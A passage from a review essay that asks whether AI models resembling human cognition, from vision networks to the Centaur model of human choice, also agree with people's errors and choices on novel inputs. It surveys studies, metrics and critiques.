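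A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call regimes.

| Regime | How well people recognised the images | Models whose errors were most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as undistorted images | Too few errors for a good comparison |
| Near | Moderately worse | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
| Far | Much worse | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
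| Extreme | No better than guessing | Excluded from the comparison |

People's patterns of confusion support grouping the conditions by regime. The patterns were more alike within a regime than between regimes, with an effect size of 0.60, compared with 0.16 when the researchers grouped conditions by type of distortion. Some of the similarity in the near regime may arise because people made few errors there.

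People agreed with each other less as the images got harder, but the two measures of agreement fell at different rates. At 5% contrast, for instance, people agreed unusually well on which images they could recognise but gave different wrong answers to the rest. Error consistency alone would have been a misleading measure of how similar their responses were.

Xu and colleagues then tested 31 models of three kinds. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbouring areas of an image, vision transformers use attention to relate all its parts, and vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and text together. The researchers averaged each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average between people. If a model averages 0.25 with people and people average 0.50 with each other, the ratio is 0.5. They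 calculated this ratio for each distortion, using one representative condition in the near regime and one in the far regime.

In the near regime, convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on undistorted images. The only exception was error consistency on blurred images. In the far regime, vision transformers agreed with people more, and convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on blurred and noisy images. Both differences were statistically significant. (The paper's introduction mistakenly swaps the two families, but its abstract and results agree.) Vision-language models ranked high in both regimes, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

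This reversal is a serious problem for any general claim that one kind of model agrees with people more than another on novel inputs. Convolutional networks would agree with people more than transformers do in a study that used only mild distortions, but less in one that used only severe distortions. Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on texture, which still correlates with shape in mildly distorted images, and that severe distortion destroys the fine detail these networks need.

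Differences in accuracy may also contribute, because images that are equally hard for people are not equally hard for every model. If people recognise half of a set of very blurred images and a network recognises a tenth, error consistency can't exceed 0.20. Error consistency is also limited when a transformer does better than people on mild distortions. But this limit can't explain why the misclassification agreement of convolutional networks was also very low in the far regime. So the networks' answers probably became less like people's, though by less than the fall in error consistency suggests.

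The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model's design either. All the convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from the standard ImageNet photographs, while the vision-language models had far more varied data. Each condition also had only four participants, so each estimate of agreement between people comes from six pairs.

The regimes are a good way to compare distortions fairly, but they reflect how difficult images are for people rather than how novel they are to a model. A researcher still has to check each model's training data before calling an image novel.

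### Recognising silhouettes

More recent models often exceed human accuracy on unusual images, which makes it easier to see whether higher accuracy brings agreement with humans. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) compared 45 models with people on four visual grouping tasks: recognising black silhouettes, finding the odd one out among three colours, doing the same with three objects, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. The paper could compare errors only on the silhouettes, because ten people's answers to each image were available for that task.

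On 80 silhouettes, people were right 71.9% of the time, and the average error consistency between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Of those, 30 had lower error consistency with people than people had with each other, at a median of 78% of the human level. The table shows people and six of these 34 models.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people | Gave people's most common answer |
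|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 | |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.738 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 | 0.800 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 | 0.812 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 | 0.713 |

The last column measures agreement most directly, because it counts how often a model gave people's most common answer, right or wrong. GPT-5.5 gave the correct answer to 61 silhouettes and people's most common answer to 64, so it must sometimes have made the typical human mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct answer to 66 but people's most common answer to 57. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was only 0.38.

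People differ a lot from each other, which makes it less striking that 30 models fell below the human level. When Athreya and Malladi compared each of the ten people with the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Twenty-seven of the 30 models fall within that range, so most of them are less typical than the average person but no less typical than some individuals.

Eighty silhouettes are also too few to rank individual models. The drop from 0.589 to 0.329 between two successive versions of Claude Opus is large enough to be worth following up, but sampling error may explain some of it. The general dissociation between accuracy and agreement is better supported, since it appears in many models and matches the earlier results on distorted images.

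The silhouettes were also not equally novel for every model. The 15 image encoders, which include CLIP and SigLIP, do not answer questions in words, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for 80 other silhouettes from the same set. The other 30 models received no such training, but the images had been public for years and may have been in their training data.

Agreement on silhouettes was a poor predictor of agreement on other tasks. The correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. DINOv2 was the best encoder at matching people's choices among colours but only average at matching their choices among objects. If agreement varies this much between simple visual tasks, a measure of process resemblance from one task may well fail to predict agreement on another.

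### What a usable score needs

An agreement score means little without a human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other. A model that scores 0.45 is doing well if pairs of people average 0.49, and badly if they average 0.80. The ceiling has to come from the same items, because people's agreement changes with difficulty. It should also be calculated the same way as the model's score. If researchers compare a model with the average of ten people, they should compare each person with the average of the other nine. Where people agree no more than chance would predict, as in the extreme regime, there is no shared human response for a model to match.

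Difficulty also has to be comparable between conditions and between people and models. Klein and colleagues recommend items on which accuracy is about 75%, and never above 90%. If a person and a model each classify 1,000 images with 75% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 62 images. At 95% accuracy, both will be wrong on only two or three, too few to tell whether their wrong answers match. Researchers can't make every model equally accurate, so they should report accuracy beside the agreement score and work out the highest score each model could have reached.

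Getting enough errors also takes many trials. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in the 2021 test. They suggest at least 1,000 trials for each person or model. When they added confidence intervals to the 2021 results, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same human data, any of the top ten models could have been second best.

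That uncertainty matters when comparing many models, because noise in the agreement scores would hide a real relation between agreement and process resemblance. More models would help only if each one has enough trials.

Open-ended questions need a different score because they have no single correct answer. For example, if people and a model each list things that could keep the rain off a camera, researchers could measure how much the model's list overlaps with each person's, and use the overlap between different people's lists as the ceiling.

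## Comparing many models: does closer resemblance go with closer agreement?

A researcher can score many models on resemblance to human cognition and on agreement with humans, then correlate the two scores. A limited search, mostly of work on semantic fluency, found no study that correlates models' switching, contiguity or frequency effects with their agreement on novel inputs, though one may exist. The closest result relates switching to originality, and most of the other evidence comes from vision.

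Nath, Dayan and Stevenson (2024), in *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 220 students and eight language models to list creative uses for a brick, do the same for a paperclip, and name animals. They counted a jump when an answer belonged to a different category from the previous one and was also dissimilar in meaning. The models jumped about as often as people when listing uses, but less often when naming animals. People who jumped often were about as original as those who jumped rarely, according to an automated scorer, but models that jumped more gave more original answers.

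Listing uses for a brick is similar to listing things that could keep the rain off a camera, so these data could help answer the question if someone measured how much each model's answers overlap with people's. However, the brick task is so common in creativity research that the models may have learned the usual answers. Originality is a poor measure of agreement, because an original answer is usually one that few people give. If frequent switching makes a model more original, it may well also reduce the model's agreement with people.

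Switching between categories was also inconsistent from one object to the other. Llama and Gemini mostly stayed within categories for the brick and mostly jumped between them for the paperclip. The correlation between the number of jumps on the two objects was 0.42 for people and 0.22 for the models' lists. If 0.22 is the reliability of a jump count from one list, that count can't correlate above √0.22, or about 0.47, with even a perfectly measured outcome. Averaging over many lists from each model would raise that limit.

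*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* examines in more detail how models switch between categories. The researchers studied five open-weight models, and in four of them they read out which words an intermediate layer ranked highest. These four were more likely to switch when fewer unused animals from the current category remained among the layer's top 25 words. Shifting the activations in certain directions raised or lowered the rate of switching. The paper does not relate switching to agreement with people on novel inputs. Five models would also be too few for a correlation, which would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.71 for eight models.

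### Predicting people's choices

The vision study closest to the question, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), compared 86 networks with people on two tasks that required learning new rules. In the first, 91 people saw 120 photographs one at a time and decided which of two dinosaurs would want each object as a gift. They learned from feedback, for example, that one dinosaur liked metallic things and the other did not. In the second, 82 people made 60 choices between pairs of photographs and saw after each choice how many points each photograph was worth. The rule always depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. No photograph appeared twice, so people had to generalise on every trial.

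The researchers fed each network's internal representation of the photographs to a simple linear model. It learned from the correct answers up to a given trial and then predicted the next one. They measured how well these predictions accounted for people's choices, right or wrong, using McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − L(model) / L(random)

L is the negative log-likelihood of the choices. A model that gave every choice a probability of 0.7 would score 1 − ln 0.7/ln 0.5, or about 0.49.

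All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. CLIP models were the seven best predictors in the first task and the six best in the second. In the first task, 16 networks, 14 of them CLIP models, predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the correct answers did. These networks probably make some of the same mistakes as people.

The table shows which properties of a network went with better prediction of people's choices.

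| Property of the network | Correlation with fit to people's choices |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the features that defined the tasks | 0.67 |
| Picks the same odd one out as people, after a linear adjustment | 0.61 |
| Picks the same odd one out as people, without adjustment | 0.54 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Matches people's similarity judgments from an independent dataset | 0.35 |
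| Separation between classes of object | 0.29 |
| Number of dimensions the representation effectively uses | −0.32 |
| Relies on the same parts of an image as people | −0.48 |

The correlation of 0.67 is weaker support for a link than it looks, because the task features, which came from a model of human similarity judgments, also determined which answers were correct. A network that resembles those features should do better at the task, and any network that does well will tend to match people who also do well. The odd-one-out scores have a similar problem, since they use the same collection of photographs and the same kind of judgment that the features came from.

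With the independent similarity judgments, which largely avoid this overlap, the correlation falls to 0.35, or about 12% of the variance. The negative correlation in the last row is a bigger problem for the claim. Networks that used the same parts of an image as people predicted people's choices less well, even though using the same parts is arguably closer to sharing a process than having similar representations is. Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching them on what whole images mean.

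Correlations across a mixed set of networks can be misleading, as a more controlled comparison shows. It uses networks that other researchers had trained on the same 15 million images with different objectives. The CLIP objective pulls together the representations of an image and its caption, while SimCLR pulls together those of two altered versions of the same image. At every model size, the CLIP networks fit people's choices better, even though the SimCLR networks were more similar to the task features, separated the classes better and used fewer dimensions. Across the full set of networks, all three properties went with a better fit. The comparison isn't perfect, because captions contain information that images lack.

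Demircan and colleagues also tested three sets of networks that other researchers had deliberately made more human-like, comparing each network with an ordinary one of the same design and training data:

- *Harmonization* trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people find important.
- *DreamSim* adjusts networks to predict people's similarity judgments about synthetic images.
- *gLocal* adjusts a network's overall representation to fit people's odd-one-out choices, while keeping each image close to its original neighbours.

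None of the three consistently improved the fit to people's choices. Harmonization and gLocal improved it for some networks, and DreamSim made it worse. Harmonization and gLocal did raise accuracy on the tasks on average, but without a reliable gain in agreement. gLocal's successes are also hard to interpret because its training used odd-one-out judgments about the same collection of photographs.

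The photographs showed ordinary objects, and networks trained on hundreds of millions of images had very probably seen similar ones, so only the rule was new. The study is therefore good evidence about how people and networks apply a new rule to fresh examples, but weaker evidence about how they respond to strange inputs.

Ahlert and colleagues tested 42 models on behavioural measures, some of which compare models' errors with people's on strange inputs such as distorted photographs. They correlated these measures with two possible signs of a shared process, which were picking the same odd one out as people and attending to the same parts of an image. The odd-one-out score correlated more with measures of V1, an early visual area of the brain, than with the other behavioural measures. The attention score did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

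That result is only weak evidence against a link. Ahlert and colleagues made so many comparisons that they set the threshold for significance at 0.0009. With 42 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 to reach that threshold, so they would probably have missed a link as strong as the 0.35 in the table.

A single resemblance score might also predict agreement at one level of difficulty but not at another. When Xu and colleagues graded distorted images by difficulty, convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mild distortions, but less on severe ones. A single score measured on ordinary photographs can't rank the two families correctly for both mild and severe distortions.

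### Do similar networks make similar mistakes?

Researchers can't record people's internal representations as easily as a network's, so several studies compare networks only with each other. These studies test the general principle that systems with similar representations behave alike. If the principle failed between networks, it probably wouldn't hold between networks and people.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Seventeen contained objects from the same 16 categories, usually distorted or redrawn, and the other three required the models to classify textures, flowers or faces. For each dataset, the researchers scored every pair of models on how similar their representations were and how similar their answers and errors were, then correlated the two sets of scores.

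| Measure of similarity | What it compares | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | The overall arrangement of images, after rotating one model's to fit the other's | 0.70 |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Which images each model represents as similar, and how similar | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The rank order of those similarities | 0.53 |
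| Linear predictivity | How well a regression predicts one model's activity from the other's | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | The directions along which the two models' activity correlates best | 0.22 |

The choice of measure therefore matters a lot. Neuroscientists often use linear predictivity to compare models with brains, but it was only weakly related to behaviour. The regression it relies on is so flexible that a trained network can predict the activity of an untrained one quite well, even though the two behave very differently.

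The high correlations for Procrustes distance and CKA may be partly due to the inclusion of untrained versions of four designs, whose representations and answers should both differ greatly from those of trained networks. Procrustes distance separated trained from untrained networks by an average of 3.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. A measure could achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones, so the correlation among trained networks, which is more relevant to choosing between finished models, could be much lower.

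Bo and colleagues do not report whether the link weakens as images become stranger. Most of their images were already unusual, so the averages suggest that the link survives distortion to some extent. But they measured representations and behaviour on the same kinds of distorted images. The claim at issue is stronger, that resemblance on familiar inputs predicts agreement on unfamiliar ones.

In the paper that introduced misclassification agreement, Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on how the link changes between datasets. They compared networks on 14 sets of distorted images and three sets of difficult natural photographs and videos. Within a dataset, networks with more similar representations generally made much more similar errors. When they pooled the datasets, almost all the correlations fell, and the correlations were substantially lower for distorted images than for natural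 ones.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three pairs of networks have similarity scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on two datasets. Their error agreement is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the first dataset, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the second. The correlation is perfect within each dataset but only 0.38 when we combine them, because the same similarity score goes with an error agreement 0.4 higher on the second dataset.

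Two of the three internal measures in that study compare the networks' confidence in each answer. A network gives the answer with the highest confidence, so similar confidences almost guarantee similar answers. The results for CKA are more informative because it was applied to an earlier stage of processing. The study also found that errors were less similar in human–model pairs than in pairs of people or pairs of models, so a rule that holds among networks might not extend to human–model pairs.

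*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tests whether models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. It measures the similarity of all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlates the results between datasets. How well similarity carried over depended mainly on what the models were trained to do, and little on their architecture or size. It carried over best among models trained without labels or captions, and less well among image classifiers and image–text models.

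The paper also reports that models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy on datasets restricted to one kind of natural image. This correlation varied widely on datasets that mixed several kinds, and was consistently low on specialised images such as tissue samples. Specialised images are probably the least like the photographs most of these models were trained on, so the correlation may have been weakest where the inputs were most novel. However, similar accuracy isn't direct evidence of agreement.

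### Accuracy on unusual images

Larger studies have asked whether models that resemble people are more accurate on difficult inputs. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, begin with a theoretical argument about learning from a few examples. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog than a chair?" If the two represent objects differently, a proportion ε of the answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

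C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

When ε is 0.1, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched student. When ε is 0.3, it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. Above 0.5 they become useful again, because a student who knows most of them are wrong can reverse them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which models that match people very well or very badly learn faster than those in between.

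Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this with 491 models and more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The results had roughly the predicted shape. By one measure of resemblance, the five models most like people averaged 60% accuracy on photographs selected because they fool networks. The five models closest to average resemblance scored 10%, and the five least like people scored 31%. The same pattern appeared on sketches and artistic renditions of objects.

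The correlations across all 491 models were much smaller. After controlling for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the researchers found correlations of 0.11 to 0.24 with accuracy on the three unusual sets, which explain at most about 6% of the remaining variance. The analysis used the squared distance of each model's resemblance score from the average, so a model far below average counts the same as one far above it. A positive correlation therefore doesn't mean that more resemblance goes with more accuracy.

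The rise at the low end of the curve may have another explanation. In the theory, low resemblance helps only if a model contradicts people on more than half the questions, and a model that agrees at chance should learn worst. The researchers note that every model in one family, BEiT, had very low resemblance and learned well from few examples. A few capable families with unusual representations could produce the rise without the mechanism in the theory. In that case, the 491 models would also provide much less independent evidence than 491 unrelated models.

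In this study, resemblance predicted learning from a single example less well when the test images were less like those used to measure resemblance. It predicted about 20% of the variance for everyday objects, like those in the similarity judgments. The relation was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel studied ordinary photographs with tiny changes designed to make a network fail. People can't see these changes, so they would presumably give the same answers as for the originals. Accuracy on these images is therefore a closer measure of agreement with people than accuracy on sketches, although it still doesn't account for human mistakes.

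Across 144 models, average scores on behavioural resemblance explained 6% of the variance in accuracy under the weakest attack and almost none under the two stronger ones. Average similarity to brain recordings explained 9% under the weakest attack and 3% under the strongest. Ordinary performance benchmarks explained 19% under the weakest attack but only 2% under the strongest.

Some individual benchmarks were much better predictors. Models that resisted the attacks tended to rely more on shape and to process texture more like biological vision. But in every category, some benchmarks correlated positively with accuracy and others negatively. Testing 105 benchmarks at three attack strengths gave 315 correlations, of which about 16 would reach the 5% significance level by chance.

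Hoak and colleagues also found that the resistant models had similar profiles across the benchmarks, and they infer that specific kinds of resemblance lead to resistance. But some of their models had been trained on attacks, which could produce both the resistance and the similar profiles.

### Predicting brain responses

*Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, a conference abstract by Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), compares 70 models on another outcome, their match to brain scans of people viewing natural and synthetic images. It uses *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's accuracy on unusual images exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. If models with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically score 40% on sketches, one that scores 46% has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

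Models that were more robust to changes in texture better matched scans of early visual areas, whichever images people had viewed. For higher visual areas, this relation appeared only when people had viewed synthetic images, not natural photographs. The abstract gives no coefficients, so it is unclear how strong the relation was.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* reports a correlation of 0.52 between a model's match to brain data and its accuracy on artistic renditions, almost the same as the 0.53 for ordinary photographs. Models that do well on ordinary photographs also tend to do well on renditions, so the correlation for renditions may add little to the one for photographs.

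### Could capability explain the link?

A more capable model might both resemble people more and agree with them more, without one causing the other. If capability has a correlation of a with resemblance and b with agreement, and nothing else connects the two, resemblance and agreement would have a correlation of a × b. If a and b were both 0.7, that would be 0.49, which is higher than many of the correlations between resemblance and human-like behaviour.

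Capability is a serious concern for brain data, where resemblance has a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy, but a smaller one for similarity judgments. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices and found a correlation of only 0.099 between a network's match to people and its ImageNet accuracy. Even if agreement correlated perfectly with ImageNet accuracy, accuracy alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1 between resemblance and agreement. That is too small to explain the correlation of 0.54 between odd-one-out scores and agreement with people's choices in Demircan and colleagues' tasks, assuming that match to people and accuracy were as weakly related in their networks.

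Training data is a more plausible common cause. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on image–text pairs or on larger and more varied collections of images matched people's judgments substantially better, while size and architecture made almost no difference. Demircan and colleagues found that networks trained on more images predicted people's choices better, and that image–text models did best. Networks could do well on both measures because they learned from similar material, such as captions that people had written. (The two studies disagree about size, which went with a better fit to people's choices in the learning tasks.)

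Differences in capability could also hide a real link between resemblance and agreement. Athreya and Malladi found that many models that were more accurate than people agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Among such models, greater capability might increase resemblance while reducing agreement, which would push the correlation towards zero.

The most useful figure for agreement alone is the correlation of 0.35 between how well models match an independent set of similarity judgments and how well they predict people's choices. It suggests a modest link, though it comes from ordinary photographs and does not control for training data. Ahlert and colleagues found no clear relation on distorted images, but their test could easily have missed one of that size. Neither study measured how models retrieve items from memory, so a researcher choosing between models by their clustering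 or switching would have to assume that these signatures predict agreement at least as well as similarity judgments do.

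## Testing models of human choice in new experiments

Correlating two scores across many models can show whether resemblance and agreement go together, but not what a particular model would predict in a new situation. Psychologists test such predictions more directly. They estimate the parameters of rival models from people's behaviour in one set of conditions, fix them, and compare how well the models predict behaviour in another set. Busemeyer and Wang formalized this method in 2000 as the generalization criterion.

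Cross-validation also tests a model on data it wasn't fitted to, but those data come from the same conditions. A flexible model can pass by reproducing what people do in those conditions, even if it has the process behind their choices wrong. Such a model is less likely to pass in different conditions.

### Extending a learned rule

In function learning, a person sees a value x, such as the length of a bar, guesses the matching value y, and then sees the correct answer. Suppose y = 2x and training covers x from 30 to 70. A purely associative model links each trained x to its y, and for a new x it predicts the y of the most similar trained x. For x = 90, it predicts about 140, because the closest trained value is 70. A model that has learned the linear rule predicts 180. Both models can fit the training data almost perfectly.

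DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel ran experiments of this kind in 1997, with straight and curved functions. People continued the trend well beyond the trained range, which the associative model can't do. But their answers were less exact than a rule would produce, and for the straight line they tended to fall somewhat short.

The model that came closest, EXAM, learns only associations but extends them in a straight line to new values. It takes its answer for the nearest trained value and adds a correction based on the local slope. Its answers near the upper edge of the trained range are slightly too low because the associations there blend with those for smaller values. For example, if its answers are 130 at x = 65 and 138 at x = 70, the slope is 8/5 = 1.6, and its answer at x = 90 is 138 + 1.6 × 20 = 170.

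At a trained value the correction is zero, so EXAM and the associative model give exactly the same answer, and data from trained values cannot distinguish them. At x = 90, their answers differ by about 30. This is a clear case of a model with a more human-like process agreeing better with people on novel inputs. It is weaker as a prediction, because DeLosh and colleagues introduced EXAM in the same paper as the results it explains.

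### Risky choices in the laboratory and online

Researchers later applied the same kind of test to neural networks trained on people's choices between gambles. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a network on the choices people made online in about 13,000 problems of this kind. Oh and Gobet (2026) report in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that the network captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

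Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) then tested how well such networks transferred between datasets, and found that the data were partly responsible for the poor transfer. When one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, online participants chose it less consistently than theory or laboratory data would suggest, and their choices were closer to an even split.

Suppose people in the laboratory choose the better gamble 95% of the time. If online participants have the same preferences but guess on a third of the problems, they will choose it (2/3) × 0.95 + (1/3) × 0.5 = 80% of the time. A network trained on the online data will predict 80% in the laboratory too, because it has learned the guessing as though it were a preference. Thomas and colleagues added a component for noisy decisions to a network trained on laboratory choices. The combined model predicted the online choices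 better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

The gambles were of a familiar kind, but the people choosing were different, and so was the care they took. A model that agrees with one group of people therefore may not agree with another. The result also favours models that represent preferences and guessing separately, because a researcher can then adjust one without changing the other.

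### Centaur

Most models in this field cover a single kind of task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much broader one, Centaur. It is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments rewritten as text. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw, each choice and its outcome.

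They tested Centaur first on new participants in familiar experiments and then on three experiments outside Psych-101:

- The *two-step task* asks people to make one choice that usually leads to a particular second choice, which may then pay a reward. Psych-101 has versions about spaceships flying to planets. The new version was about magic carpets.
- *Maggie's farm* is a three-option version of the horizon task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. Psych-101 contains tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three.
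- The *logical reasoning* test used questions based on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Psych-101 has no logical reasoning experiments.

The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of people's responses, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or 0.64, for the response a person gave.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
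|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the new tasks, the researchers fitted each cognitive model to the most similar experiment in Psych-101, much as Busemeyer and Wang's method requires. On Maggie's farm, this gave a weak baseline for judging Centaur. The cognitive model scored 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.10 (ln 3) expected from guessing evenly among three options, so little of what it learned transferred. The comparison with Llama is more informative, and Centaur's advantage is large there.

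The logical reasoning result is harder to interpret. LSAT questions have five options, and guessing uniformly at random among them gives a score of 1.61. Unless many of the responses were choices among more than five options, Centaur did no better than guessing, although it outperformed Llama.

These tasks were new relative to Psych-101, but Llama's original training data probably included descriptions of some of them. They also differ in how new they are: the magic carpet version changes only the story around a familiar task, while logical reasoning is a different kind of problem. Binz and colleagues tested six more experimental paradigms, including moral decisions and economic games, and report that Centaur captured people's behaviour in all of them. Smaller models and models without fine-tuning did so less consistently.

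### Does Centaur use the task?

Critics soon asked how Centaur makes its predictions. Its input includes the person's earlier choices, and people often repeat a choice or alternate between options. A model could use those habits to predict the next choice without using information about the task.

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu reduced Centaur's input to little more than the earlier choices, and it kept most of its accuracy. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the input on the four tasks where Centaur did best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the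 choices were left.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions. The test with misleading instructions is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what a particular person did, and the transcript shows someone who pressed other keys as well as J. A human reader would also stop expecting J every time after a few trials. The test with choices alone is more convincing, but the cognitive models were a low standard of comparison. They used one set of parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up each person's habits from that person's earlier choices. Every change also made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so it had been using at least some of the information that was removed.

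Oh and Gobet give the most detailed answer to this criticism. They fine-tuned their own, smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. To measure what survived, they used

R = (ln k − L(reduced)) / (ln k − L(full))

where k is the number of options, ln k is the score for guessing, and L is the model's negative log-likelihood with the reduced or full transcript. With two options, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scores 0.493 with the full transcript and 0.525 without the instructions, R is 0.168/0.200 = 0.84.

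| What the model received | Information retained (R) |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Stimuli and outcomes replaced by vague phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

The small loss without instructions agrees with Liu and Ding. The much larger loss without the content of the stimuli and outcomes does not fit the idea that earlier choices are enough. Oh and Gobet say that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not for the average experiment.

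Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in an odd-one-out task, where each trial is independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

These results make a pure shortcut unlikely, but they probably overstate how much the models rely on content. Losing information should at worst reduce a model to guessing, which gives an R of 0. Negative values mean that the models gave high probability to wrong choices, perhaps because they were never trained on transcripts full of phrases like "some points". Part of the loss may therefore come from the unfamiliar input. The tests also used Oh and Gobet's models, not Centaur itself. And a model can use the same information as a person but process it differently.

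### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

A model that predicts each of a person's choices well may still behave unlike a person when it has to make all the choices itself. Suppose someone chooses option A for 55 trials and option B for the next 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But when the same model makes the choices itself, it repeats its first choice on every trial and never switches.

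Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both on predicting choices and on making its own. In their first task, one option paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted the choices better than Llama, but when it acted alone it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama's own choices looked more like the expected pattern. This shows that a model can predict choices well without making similar choices itself. It is weaker evidence of how far Centaur is from people, because the comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model rather than from people.

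The horizon task did have human data. People have either one or six free choices, and they explore more when they have six because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's individual choices about as well as a standard learning model did. When it made the choices itself, it did not explore more when it had six, and its choices did not improve over the trials as people's did.

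Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur passed a similar test. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored to a similar degree. They counted the point totals as equivalent if they were within three points, slightly more than the standard deviation among people. Two players can also earn similar totals with different patterns of choices, so the results on points need not conflict. But the two papers seem to disagree about exploration, perhaps because they measured it differently.

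Namazova and colleagues' third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's fine-tuning data. People sort cards by a rule they have to work out, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices and reproduced their behaviour better than Centaur did. Centaur made far more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

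### Limits that people have and Centaur lacks

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition and therefore behaves implausibly when an experiment changes. Their clearest example is the digit-span task, in which a person repeats a list of digits and most people can manage about seven. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur fitted human responses better than cognitive models did at the list lengths its developers had tested, but it could also repeat lists of up to 64 digits perfectly. When it failed, it failed on the whole list, whereas people usually get part of it right.

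This is the same problem as in function learning. On short lists, a model with unlimited memory and one with limited memory can give the same answers. They differ only on lists longer than people can remember. If a researcher knows that people have this memory limit, checking whether a model has it too should help predict where the model will stop agreeing with people.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this argument in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory should rule out some results, such as better recall of longer lists. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce those results as easily as the real ones, so its success does little to explain why people behave as they do. They also point out that people took part in the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur received written versions that nobody had given to people. Some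 disagreement between Centaur and people on a new task could therefore come from converting the task to text.

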